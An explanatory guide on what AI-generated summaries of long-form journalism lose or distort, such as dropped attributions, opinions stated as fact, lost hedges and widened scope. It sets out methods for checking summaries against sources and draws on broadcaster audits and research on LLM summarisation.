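# What AI summaries of long-form journalism lose or change, and how to check them

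## What a summary of a long article should preserve

People use language models, AI systems that produce text, to condense articles into summaries they can read in under a minute. Long-form journalism, meaning features, essays and investigations of several thousand words, loses the most when condensed. To judge a summary, a reader has to compare it with the source article. Names, dates and figures are easy to compare, but a summary can get all of them right and still give its reader the wrong idea of what the writer argued or how sure the writer was.

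### Where readers meet these summaries

Some readers ask an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to summarize an article or a news topic. Many more get a summary without asking, on a search page. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026, 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who said they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%, though part of that rise may come from people noticing them more.

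Other countries look similar. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey in nine countries, including Argentina and Japan. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in search in the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. Far fewer people deliberately use AI for news. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% now do, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Across all nine countries, 72% of those who do trust what they get.

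*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) describes a larger survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 34% have the chatbot summarise news, which is the most common use in Canada and the UK. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. Only 9% of the same respondents use chatbots for news at all, so a bit under half of users say they regularly go to the source. The rest often read only the chatbot's version. These figures cover news and search in general, including both long and short articles.

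Publishers have begun to offer summaries too. In August 2026, *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reported that the paper had given a small subset of visitors a new search page, which answers queries with excerpts, links and AI-generated summaries of Times stories. It was the news side's first test of AI text that reaches readers without review by a journalist or editor. A spokesperson said the feature was experimental and meant to improve search. Jim Luttrell, chair of the union's unit at the paper, said that AI summaries had "made embarrassing mistakes" every time anyone had deployed them. The tool draws only on the Times's own journalism, which should keep out other websites' errors, but a summary can still misstate accurate reporting, as The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers* points out. At that point the paper had not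 said which model it was using, whether the summaries were labelled, or what would happen when one was wrong.

### How a long article differs from a news report

Most short news reports follow what journalists call the inverted pyramid. The most important information comes first and each later paragraph matters less, so a reader can stop anywhere and an editor short of space can cut from the bottom. The first paragraph or two will usually do as a summary.

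Long articles mostly don't follow the inverted pyramid, which puts the most important information first. *Story Structures*, a chapter from an online journalism course, recommends that structure for breaking news and shorter hard-news stories and describes several alternatives for longer work. A feature may open with an anecdote about one person, move to the general issue, explore its aspects through quotations from different people, and return to the first person at the end. Some long features and nonfiction books hold back the full story until near the end. If an article opens with an anecdote, anyone who treats the opening as the most important part will summarise the anecdote instead of the issue.

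Many features state their theme early, in a paragraph that American newsrooms call the nut graf. This paragraph sometimes works as a summary, but it may leave out the ending. In a book extract published by Poynter (2003), the writing coach Chip Scanlan passes on a warning from James B. Stewart, a former front-page editor at The Wall Street Journal, never to give away the ending in the nut graf. The sections that follow in a story like this alternate between support for the thesis and material that runs against it. In Scanlan's example, a story about preteens who diet, the second section turns to obesity among American children, which is also a real problem, and the third returns to the main theme with medical evidence. A summary that led with the obesity section could be accurate in every sentence but would still present the counterpoint as the main theme.

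Scenes in a feature often serve as evidence. Scanlan quotes the opening of a newspaper story by Julia Malone, where crews on a rush schedule blast through rock in Virginia to build two miles of expressway that will lead only to a turnaround. In the next paragraph, Malone explains that the road shows how a small item in a federal bill can buy a town something very large. A summary can omit the blasting, but if it keeps the general claim and drops the road, readers can't tell what kind of support the claim had or that the writer was arguing from a particular case.

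A summary should also preserve voice, the tone and manner by which a reader recognises an author and knows how to take a sentence. Mark Kramer, a practitioner and teacher of narrative journalism, describes its narrator in Nieman Storyboard's *Breakable Rules for Literary Journalists* as frank, ironic, puzzled, judgemental and sometimes self-mocking. Daily reporters learn to keep all of that out of their writing. American newspapers have for decades shared what Kramer, in Nieman Storyboard's *The power and purpose of a writer’s voice*, calls "the voice of authority". AI summaries tend to use something close to that official voice, so a plainly ironic remark can turn into a flat statement.

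Kramer also lists promises that writers in this genre now keep: they do not invent quotations, misstate chronology, distort the proportion of events, or attribute thoughts to people who never said they had them. Readers of a summary will probably assume that these promises still hold, but a summary can easily break some of them by accident. For example, Kramer allows a writer to put a Tuesday scene before a Monday scene as long as the reader knows about it. A summary that keeps that order but drops the explanation misstates the chronology.

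Finally, a long article collects claims of varying certainty from many people. One of Scanlan's examples is a student reporter's story about elderly residents of a Florida neighbourhood who complain about children with oversized water guns. The residents "tell stories of guns filled with bleach, hot pepper and even garlic". Scanlan approves of the attribution, the words that show whose claim it is, because it lets readers judge the claim's credibility. Without it, the newspaper would be asserting that children load water guns with bleach. An investigation may contain dozens of such claims, some from court records, some from a former employee with a grudge, and some that are the writer's own guesses. When European public broadcasters tested AI assistants on news questions, they checked for opinion presented as fact.

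### How a language model writes a summary

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary restates the article's content in new words. Language models write abstractive summaries unless asked to quote.

The model receives the article together with an instruction, for example to summarise it in 150 words. It then calculates, for every word it could write next, how probable that word is given the article, the instruction and whatever it has written so far. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the summary consists of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, then:

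P(summary | article) = P(w₁ | article) × P(w₂ | article, w₁) × P(w₃ | article, w₁, w₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Researchers call this conditional text generation because every word choice depends on the article. The procedure never picks out a sentence of the article to keep, and nothing built into it compares the new sentence with the article's sentences. Recent models may draft and check before they answer, but they check by generating more text in the same way. The probabilities also depend on everything the model learned in training, so a summary can include a fact that isn't in the article.

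Models vary widely in how much of an article's wording they reuse. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, tested four small, older models on 100 news articles and measured what share of each summary's words also appeared in the article. For two of the models it was about 97%, so they were nearly copying, even though they were free to rewrite. A third, trained on one-sentence summaries of BBC stories, reused 68% on BBC articles, compared with 61% for human-written summaries of the same articles. Current assistants are far larger and may fall anywhere in that range.

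*GenerationPrograms* (2025) used an automatic checker to compare summaries with their source documents. Extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the source, were the most faithful on average, while abstractive ones were closer in wording to a set of reference answers. But copied sentences can also mislead. If a writer sets out an opponent's case in one paragraph and answers it in the next, a summary that copies only the first paragraph attributes the opponent's view to the writer, even though every word is authentic.

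### Faithfulness, truth and coverage

A summary is faithful when its content matches that of its source article, whether or not the article is true. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes unfaithful content as information that is "neither grounded in nor aligned with the source document".

A summary can be faithful to an article without being true. Suppose a feature about a mill town gives 1987 as the year the mill closed, but it closed in 1986. A summary that repeats the wrong year is faithful to the article, while one that gives 1986 is true but unfaithful. The correction helps someone who only wants to know about the mill, but it hides a mistake from someone who wants to know what is in the article, and that mistake might affect how far to trust the rest. It is better to give the article's date and add a clearly marked comment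 that it appears to be wrong.

Researchers have disagreed about how much it matters when a summary adds true information that isn't in the article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC story about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. The story never gives the year of the election, but one model correctly added 2016, as did the journalist who wrote the BBC's one-line summary. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable if they are correct and improve the summary, but conceded that the field had no consensus. The question was mostly theoretical then, since over 90% of what their systems added from outside the article was wrong. It has become practical because models now contain far more factual knowledge.

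Adding a year for context does little harm, but a stricter rule about additions seems right for journalism in general, because people read the summary as an account of what the writer found and thought. If the model adds a motive or a judgement, even a correct one, readers will wrongly attribute it to the writer.

Coverage is the share of the article's important content that appears in the summary. If a careful reader lists twenty main points and the summary includes nine, coverage is 45%. Researchers' instructions to human judges separate coverage from faithfulness. Hardly any summary could pass as faithful if omitting details counted against it. For example, in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence counts as consistent with its source even if it omits specific details or replaces them with broader terms, as long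 as it keeps the original meaning.

The two measures together can still miss a serious failure. Suppose a profile of a doctor spends most of its length on accusations against her and reports, near the end, that an inquiry cleared her. A summary could list the accusations, say who made each one, and be faithful in every sentence. If it left out only the inquiry's finding, and the article had twenty main points, its coverage would be 95%. Yet its readers would think the doctor was probably guilty.

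### Which losses mislead

A 6,000-word article cut to 150 words keeps one word in forty. A 600-word news report cut to the same length keeps one in four, and its writer has already put the important part at the top. Tighter phrasing makes up only some of the difference. If the long article quotes fifteen people, ten words for each would fill the entire summary. Most of the scenes, quotations and jokes therefore have to go, so an omission is not in itself a flaw.

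The losses worth looking for are the ones that leave a reader with a false belief about the article. A workable test is to imagine someone who has read only the summary describing the article to someone who has read all of it, and to ask whether the listener would call any of the description wrong, rather than just incomplete. A summary that omits the cello playing of the doctor in the profile leaves its reader knowing a little less, but one that omits the inquiry leaves its reader mistaken about the doctor.

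A summary need not preserve an article's humour, but it must not report a joke as fact. If a columnist writes that the council has been studying a pothole for so long that it now qualifies for heritage protection, the summary can omit the line or say plainly that the council has been slow. A summary that says the pothole has heritage protection misreports the column.

The same standard applies to the rest of the article. A summary may rearrange an argument, but it should not present an objection as the writer's conclusion when the writer goes on to answer it. It may leave out a witness, but if it includes the witness's suspicion, it should not report it as a finding. Lack of space can justify omitting a scene, but rarely the words that prevent these errors. In a 150-word summary, "may" takes one word and "a former colleague believes" takes four, less than 3% of the total.

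## Checking who said it: opinions and interpretations stated as fact

A summary can drop an attribution without leaving any sign of it. If "a former foreman believes" is cut from the front of a sentence, the rest is still grammatical and looks like any other fact. Readers can discover that the claim was the foreman's belief only by comparing the summary with the article.

### How to run the check

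A reader can check a summary one sentence at a time by finding the passage in the article that supports each sentence and working out who makes the claim there. It may be a named source, a court document, the writer, or nobody. The reader can then ask whether someone who had read only the summary would know who made the claim.

Many sentences need to be split into separate claims before their sources can be checked. "The mill closed in 1987 because its owners wanted the land" contains a date, which the writer may have taken from company records, and a motive, which may come from one angry employee. Even a single adjective can be one person's opinion. When the BBC tested AI assistants in December 2024, ChatGPT and Copilot both described the proposed limits on access to assisted dying in the UK as "strict" and cited the BBC. The word came from Kim Leadbeater, the MP who had introduced the bill.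 The BBC had also quoted MPs and campaigners who opposed the bill, but the answers left out their views.

Reporters often name a speaker once and then use only "she said", or no attribution at all, for several paragraphs, so the checker has to read back from the claim to find the name.

Software can help find the passage. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that links every statement in a summary of several news articles to stretches of the source text, to help people check it. But "attributable" there means that a statement can be traced to a passage, regardless of who is speaking in it. A sentence that presents a politician's boast as fact would still link to the paragraph containing the boast.

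### Four errors

Suppose a feature about a mill town reports that the owners refused a loan in 1986, closed the mill in 1987 and sold the land in 1989. A former foreman tells the writer that the owners wanted the mill to fail. The writer spends a week in the town and concludes that people there stopped trusting employers. A summary could go wrong in four ways.

| Error | Line in the summary | What the article contains |
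|---|---|---|
| A source's opinion becomes fact | The owners wanted the mill to fail. | The foreman's belief |
| The author's interpretation becomes fact | The closure destroyed the town's trust in employers. | The writer's conclusion after a week of interviews |
| The summariser's own inference becomes fact | The owners refused the loan so that they could sell the land. | The refusal and the sale, which nobody in the article connects |
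| An opinion goes to the wrong person or to the publisher | The newspaper accuses the owners of wanting the mill to fail. | An accusation that only the foreman makes |

The inference about the loan is probably the hardest to catch, because a checker who looks up the refusal and the sale will find both, and only the "so that" is new. Copilot made a similar error when the German broadcaster ZDF asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Its answer combined the public argument about the gesture with Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump and implied that one had caused the other. The ZDF page it cited was a photo gallery that did not specifically address the question.

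When a summary leaves out an attribution, readers who know it is a summary can supply "the article says" for themselves. This works fairly well for the author's own interpretations, since someone reading a summary of an opinion column will take an unattributed judgement to be the columnist's. It works badly for the views of other people in the article. If the summary states a foreman's suspicion without attributing it to him, a reader who supplies "the article says" will believe that the newspaper made the accusation. On a search page, where readers may not be thinking about any particular article, they will take the suspicion as fact.

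### How much of an article is reported speech

Much of the text in news articles can go wrong in this way. For *SUMREN*, Gangi Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues (2022) had people mark every reported statement, quoted or paraphrased, in 633 news articles about 132 events. They found 10,762 statements, about 17 per article, which made up 45% of the text. The standard collections that researchers had used to train and test news summarisers focused on the events, with little coverage of these statements.

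The same researchers explain why reported speech is hard to condense. One person's statements can be spread over the whole article, unlike the main facts of a news report, and a single quotation may run across several sentences. The speaker may be "Nateghi" in one paragraph, "the professor" in another and "she" in a third, and a summariser has to recognise that these are the same person. Good summaries of speech also need more rewording, which can alter what the person meant. In the summaries that annotators wrote for the project, 93% of four-word sequences did not appear in the source, compared with about 80% for the summaries in two standard newspaper collections.

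Gangi Reddy and colleagues built a system that finds each statement and its speaker, matches the different names for the same speaker, groups the statements by person, and only then summarises each group. Its summaries were more faithful to the articles than those from systems that were given the articles and asked to summarise what a given person had said. The study used 2022 models, so the size of the gain may mean little now. The order still works well for a human checker, who can list who speaks in the article before judging what the summary attributes to them.

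One of the project's model summaries also shows how an attribution can carry over to later sentences. It condenses remarks by Charles Hurt, a Fox News contributor, about Democrats after the riot at the US Capitol. The first sentence begins "Charles Hurt suggested" and the second "He said". The last sentence, that Democrats don't seem to intend any soul-searching, has no attribution. This does little harm in a summary devoted to Hurt's remarks, because the reader knows whose views these are. If the sentence were copied into a summary of the whole article, it would present a partisan judgement as fact. A checker can therefore assume that an attribution carries over, but only until another speaker or a plain fact appears.

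Quotations also carry moral judgements, which summaries can lose. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), experts compared summaries from a plain request with summaries from methods designed to keep the article's moral language. The plain-request summaries scored significantly lower, and one reason the experts gave was that they dropped politicians' morally loaded quotations. The test used only 24 samples, too few to show which of the designed methods worked best. The study also warns that a model without guidance may add its own moral judgements to neutral passages. For attribution, dropping a quotation does less harm than keeping its loaded word without naming the speaker, as happened with "strict".

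### The broadcasters' study

The best-known figures on opinion and fact come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media. Public broadcasters in 18 countries, 22 in all, put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites, but lifted the blocks while they collected the answers, between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

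Finland's Yle took part in two languages, so a full set would have been 2,760 answers (23 × 30 × 4). After refusals, failed attempts and staff absences, 2,709 remained. The 271 journalists who rated answers to the core and optional local questions did not know which assistant had produced each answer. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation and context, each as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A significant issue was one that could materially mislead a reader.

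Each broadcaster's project team then checked every significant issue to see whether the evidence supported it. That would have removed false alarms but not found problems the first journalist had missed, so the rates may be a little low. On the other hand, the raters worked for organisations that want AI companies to face stricter rules on how they use news.

At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity.

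The 45% figure is the share of answers with a significant issue, and an answer with no link to any source counted as having one even if everything in it was right. A missing link is a real fault because it makes an answer hard to check, but it doesn't misrepresent anyone's reporting. This makes the figure easy to misread in the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), which goes on to say that they do so "45% of the time".

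### How often opinion became fact

About 6% of answers had a significant issue with distinguishing opinion from fact, with rates between 6% and 8% for the four assistants. The counts in the EBU report's appendix add up to 176 answers with a significant issue and another 474 with a lesser one, so about 24% of all answers failed to some extent to distinguish the two. In 107 of the 176, the problem involved the broadcaster's own journalism. That is about 5% of the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned that journalism.

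These rates are probably too low for long articles, because several of the study's 30 questions left almost no room for opinion. One asked how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, and only 9% of the answers to it had a significant issue other than sourcing. The figure was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which the EBU listed among the topics that need a clear distinction between fact and opinion. A feature or an investigation is usually more like the Orbán question.

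The 6% also leaves out some of the errors in the table above. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the failures that the journalists found, divides this category into opinions not clearly marked as opinions and opinions attributed wrongly or vaguely. It places false links between events, such as the one about Musk's resignation, under accuracy. An assistant's own judgements come under editorialisation, which the study measured separately. News reports from public broadcasters also contain relatively little of the writer's own interpretation, so the study provides little evidence of how often summaries state an author's interpretation as fact. In long-form journalism that could well be the most common of the four errors, but there is no good measurement of it.

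The rate also ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters. Each set of ratings covered only about 120 answers, so 1% is roughly one answer and 17% about twenty. If every broadcaster had faced the same underlying rate, nearly all of them would probably have fallen between 2% and 12% by chance, so something else must have contributed. The assistants may handle opinion worse in some languages, or journalists in some newsrooms may judge it more strictly. The EBU gave all the journalists the same briefing and examples, but accepts that differences in judgement probably remained.

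### The BBC's two rounds

Only the BBC had earlier results to compare with. In its first round, in December 2024, 12% of 362 answers (about 43) had a significant problem separating opinion from fact. In the second, about six months later, 3% of 237 answers (about 7) did. That drop is too large to put down to chance. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell by a smaller proportion, from 51% to 37%.

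Better assistants are the most likely explanation for at least part of the drop, but the two rounds differed in other ways. The second round used slightly different definitions. It also used different questions, chosen further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories. The BBC used paid or business versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which makes the improvement more impressive. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, both times.

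The BBC's 3% is also near the bottom of the range across broadcasters, so the BBC's improvement may not hold for the others. None of them took part in the first round.

The BBC's report on the first round also gives a figure of 10%, which people sometimes quote alongside the 12%. It refers to 23 cases, over half from Perplexity, among the answers that cited the BBC. In some, the assistant stated an opinion as fact. In others, a BBC article set out several views on a disputed subject, and the assistant gave one as fact and attributed it to the BBC.

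### Working through the cases

Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". It based this on an interview in which the politician Alexandr Vondra made the claim, but didn't mention him. Czech Radio's evaluator called the whole text highly misleading because it turned an interviewee's remarks into facts. Copilot's sentence went on to say that membership "is considered an effective defense". This sounds more careful, but a reader still can't tell whether that is the view of military historians or of one politician. The EBU's toolkit treats vague attribution as an error when it affects the quality of the answer.

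When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated the US tariffs, Copilot replied, without attribution, that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners, taking into account factors such as industry subsidies. The evaluator pointed out that this was the White House's explanation and that several economists had refuted it. Adding "according to the White House" would fix the attribution, but readers still wouldn't know that the explanation was disputed, and many would assume that a government knows how it set its own tariffs. A summary that includes a claim should also include any serious challenge to it that the article reports.

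Gemini's answer to the Swedish broadcaster SVT about Orbán is the most instructive of the three because it started out correctly. Near the top, Gemini wrote that SVT and other sources "report that there is widespread criticism" of his rule. Further down, it referred to "critics, including SVT and other news sources", who argue that his reforms have undermined democratic institutions. By the end, it listed SVT among many commentators who "point out" that he is gradually dismantling liberal democracy. Gemini had turned SVT from a reporter of the criticism into one of the critics, an error SVT called "deeply troubling". The change from "report" to "point out" also presents the criticism as correct, because people can only point out something that is true. "Reveal", "acknowledge" and "show" have the same effect, while "claim" tends to suggest doubt. A checker should compare the summary's verbs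 with those in the article.

Attributing a view to the wrong person can also give it authority it never had. Perplexity reported that the UK's Covid-19 inquiry had described the early response to the pandemic in Wales as "passive, slow and disjointed". Kirsten Heaven, a lawyer representing bereaved families at the inquiry, had said this. A public inquiry is supposed to weigh the evidence from all sides, while a lawyer speaks for a client. Long investigations often draw on hearings and lawsuits, so summaries of them can easily make the same mistake, for example by reporting an allegation in a legal filing as something that "a court found".

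Sometimes a summary attributes a statement to the right person but describes that person wrongly. In an answer about why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, Perplexity attributed a statement to a "commentator" without mentioning that the person was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. If an article mentions a speaker's interest in the matter, the summary should normally include it.

### From answers to summaries

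All of these figures describe answers to news questions. To answer a question, an assistant has to find, choose and combine sources, and it can confuse speakers at any of those steps. An assistant summarizing one article doesn't have to search and has fewer publishers to mix up, which should reduce errors. But a long article may quote fifteen people, and a short summary leaves little space to name them. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

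Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources may also have caused some errors that would not occur in an ordinary summary. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to another organisation or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the wording of the request without using the sources. If so, summaries of a supplied article should contain fewer false claims about the publisher, although what happened in SVT's case could still happen whenever an article reports criticism.

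The results are also old for this technology. The tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ChatGPT had already moved to GPT-5 when the report came out in October 2025. The EBU said then that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, when the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

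Later audits cover related problems but don't measure how often AI states opinion as fact. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. One of its five criteria, transparency, includes distinguishing fact from opinion. Full Fact found that the models were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources, but transparency also covers uncertainty and the quality of citations, so the finding doesn't show how often the models failed to distinguish opinion from fact.

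*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Repeating a government's false claim as fact is an attribution error as well as a factual one. Search summaries are the AI summaries most people see, so this result is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away. Other audits in 2026 tried to lead chatbots into repeating falsehoods or softening extremist ideas, which has little to do with summarising an article. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) covers several of them and quotes a Princeton report's warning that AI answers may reduce carefully verified work to "an unsourced assertion provided as a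 neutral overview". This describes lost attribution well, but the report presents it as a risk and gives no rate.

Nobody can yet say how often a current model drops attributions when it summarises one long article. But checking for dropped attributions is much quicker with one article, because everything the summary should rest on is in the same place. The broadcasters' journalists reported that a single answer could take hours to verify, largely because they had to track down its sources.

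### When attribution can go

Attribution is harder to judge when the article supports an interpretation very well. Suppose an investigation prints emails in which engineers warned of a chemical leak, shows that the directors replied to them, and concludes that the company hid the leak to protect a sale. The summary may not need to say whose conclusion this is. "The author claims" would understate the evidence, and attributing everything in the same way makes a documented conclusion sound like a hunch.

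Too much attribution can mislead. In the BBC's first round, Gemini's answer about whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent ended with the line that this was up to each individual to decide. A jury had convicted her, and the BBC judged the answer misleading because it treated the verdict as one opinion among others. A similar problem arises with science. Copilot credited ZDF with an analysis that climate change had increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, and ZDF objected that the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. The objection is fair, but "Barnes believes" would be a poor correction because it makes a research finding sound like a personal view. The EBU's toolkit warns against implying a false balance between opinions of unequal strength.

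In the leak example, the summary should separate the evidence from the writer's interpretation of it. It can state without attribution that the emails exist and that the directors replied to them, if the article documents this and nobody disputes it. The claim that the company acted to protect the sale is about motive, so it should keep both its attribution and its support: "The article concludes from internal emails that the company hid the leak to protect a sale." Readers then know that this is the writer's conclusion and that it is based on more than suspicion.

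A summary can drop attribution when a claim can be checked, the article states or documents it as fact, and no one with relevant knowledge seriously disputes it. The date the mill closed meets that standard. So does a verdict, if the summary reports it as an event, because "a jury convicted her" is true even if the jury was wrong. A well-established scientific finding usually meets it too, even if the article quotes only one scientist. If the checker has any doubt that the finding is well established, the scientist's name should stay.

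A summary should say who made a claim about motives, blame or a person's character, however strong the evidence is. It should do the same for statements about what ought to happen. "It is crucial to limit global warming" is a judgement about what matters, even if nearly everyone agrees with it, unlike a measurement of how much the planet has warmed.

A summary can attribute opinions without filling up with "she said" and "he believes". For an essay with one author, a single "Osei argues that" at the start can cover a whole paragraph, as long as the summary names anyone else whose opinion appears in it.

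## Checking certainty: hedges, scope and admitted ignorance

A summary can name the right person but misstate how sure that person was. "Osei argues that the dam may fail" and "Osei argues that the dam will fail" both pass an attribution check, but only the first contains a hedge, a word or phrase that limits how certain a claim is.

### How to run the check

The checker starts with the article and underlines every hedge in it. Hedges include words such as "may", "perhaps", "suggests" and "appears", and limits on scope, such as "in this sample" or "among the officers who spoke to me". The checker also underlines admissions of ignorance, such as "nobody knows" or "the records don't say".

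The checker next finds the matching claim in the summary. If the summary omits the claim, losing the hedge does no harm. If the claim is there, the checker grades each version as possible, likely or established, and compares the grades. "May have" and "one theory is" count as possible, "probably" and "the evidence points to" as likely, and a flat statement as established. A question the article leaves open gets no grade, and the summary should leave it open too.

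Three grades are crude, but people don't agree well enough to use many more. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had 129 people judge which of two versions of a sentence sounded more certain. Their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two careful readers may well disagree about whether "very likely" is stronger than "probably", but both should notice when a summary turns "may" into a plain statement of fact.

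An article may express doubt about a claim far from where it makes the claim. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly academic papers stated their main result in different sections. In six of the eight journals, the discussion section was more cautious than the abstract or the conclusion. A feature can similarly state a firm thesis near the top and give the reasons for doubting it several thousand words later. A checker who judges the article's certainty only from where the thesis first appears will pass a summary that overstates it.

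It also helps to read the summary by itself and look for boosters, words such as "clearly" and "proves" that make a claim sound more certain. The article should support each one. Software can run similar checks, and *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists six questions about certainty.

If the article gives a probability as a number, the summary should keep the number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models were fairly consistent when they saw the same input again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the numbers, so a more likely event could get a phrase that made it sound less likely. They were even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Most of the nine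 were small models, but the group also included GPT-5.4.

A summary can understate certainty as well as overstate it. If an investigation documents a payment, writing that it "may" have happened is the same kind of error.

### Three changes to one sentence

Suppose the feature about the mill town contains this sentence: "Among the 31 former dyers the clinic examined, the solvent may have damaged nine people's lungs, and nobody knows why the others stayed healthy." A summary could overstate its claims in three ways.

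| Change | Line in the summary | What the article supports |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge disappears | The solvent damaged the lungs of nine of the 31 former dyers the clinic examined. | Damage is possible |
| The scope widens | The solvent may have damaged the lungs of nearly a third of the mill's workers. | Nine of the 31 dyers examined |
| An explanation replaces "nobody knows" | The other dyers stayed healthy because they spent less time near the vats. | No explanation |

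A checker who has underlined "may" in the original can easily spot when the summary drops it. Widened scope is harder to spot, because the summary can keep the hedge and get the arithmetic right. Nine is nearly a third of 31, but dyers worked closest to the solvent and those who were ill were more likely to visit a clinic, so the share among all the mill's workers was probably much lower. In a real case, a ChatGPT response to the BBC gave the number of bird flu cases "in the UK and Europe" as only seven. According to the EBU's toolkit, that was the number for the UK alone.

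The line about the vats contradicts the article, which said that nobody had an answer, though it may sound like a sensible inference. Perplexity made a similar error when Czech Radio asked it whether surrogacy is legal in the Czech Republic. Czech law neither permits nor prohibits surrogacy, but Perplexity reported a complete ban.

### How often models widen the scope

The most detailed evidence on scope comes from summaries of science papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts from 200 papers in leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. The older models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and the newer ones, tested in March 2025, included ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7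 Sonnet.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not count hedges. They coded a text as "generalised" if its conclusions did at least one of these things:

- made a claim about a whole category without a quantity such as "many" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective"
- stated a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which were summaries, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95, far higher than for the judgements of certainty described above. This makes sense because it is easy to see whether a verb is in the past tense or a number is missing. For the same reason, someone checking by hand should find scope easier to judge than strength.

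One of the originals reported that a diabetes drug, dulaglutide, was "superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. It named the doses and the other treatments, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving glycaemic control in such patients. The summary omitted the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe".

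Across all abstracts and models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals, but the models differed greatly. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalised conclusion. The summaries of those 100 abstracts compare as follows.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
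| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

On the medical abstracts, the share of texts that generalised rose from 20% for the originals to 89% for Llama 3.3's summaries, so the summaries were between four and five times as likely to generalise. People often say they were 39 times as likely, a figure that appears in the paper and in Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025). That figure is a ratio of odds, which grows much faster than a ratio of shares when the shares are high.

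Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions produced summaries that differed significantly from the originals. But in their table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in twice as many texts as the originals did, and in only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralised. With 100 abstracts per model, a test can easily miss a real difference.

### Asking for accuracy

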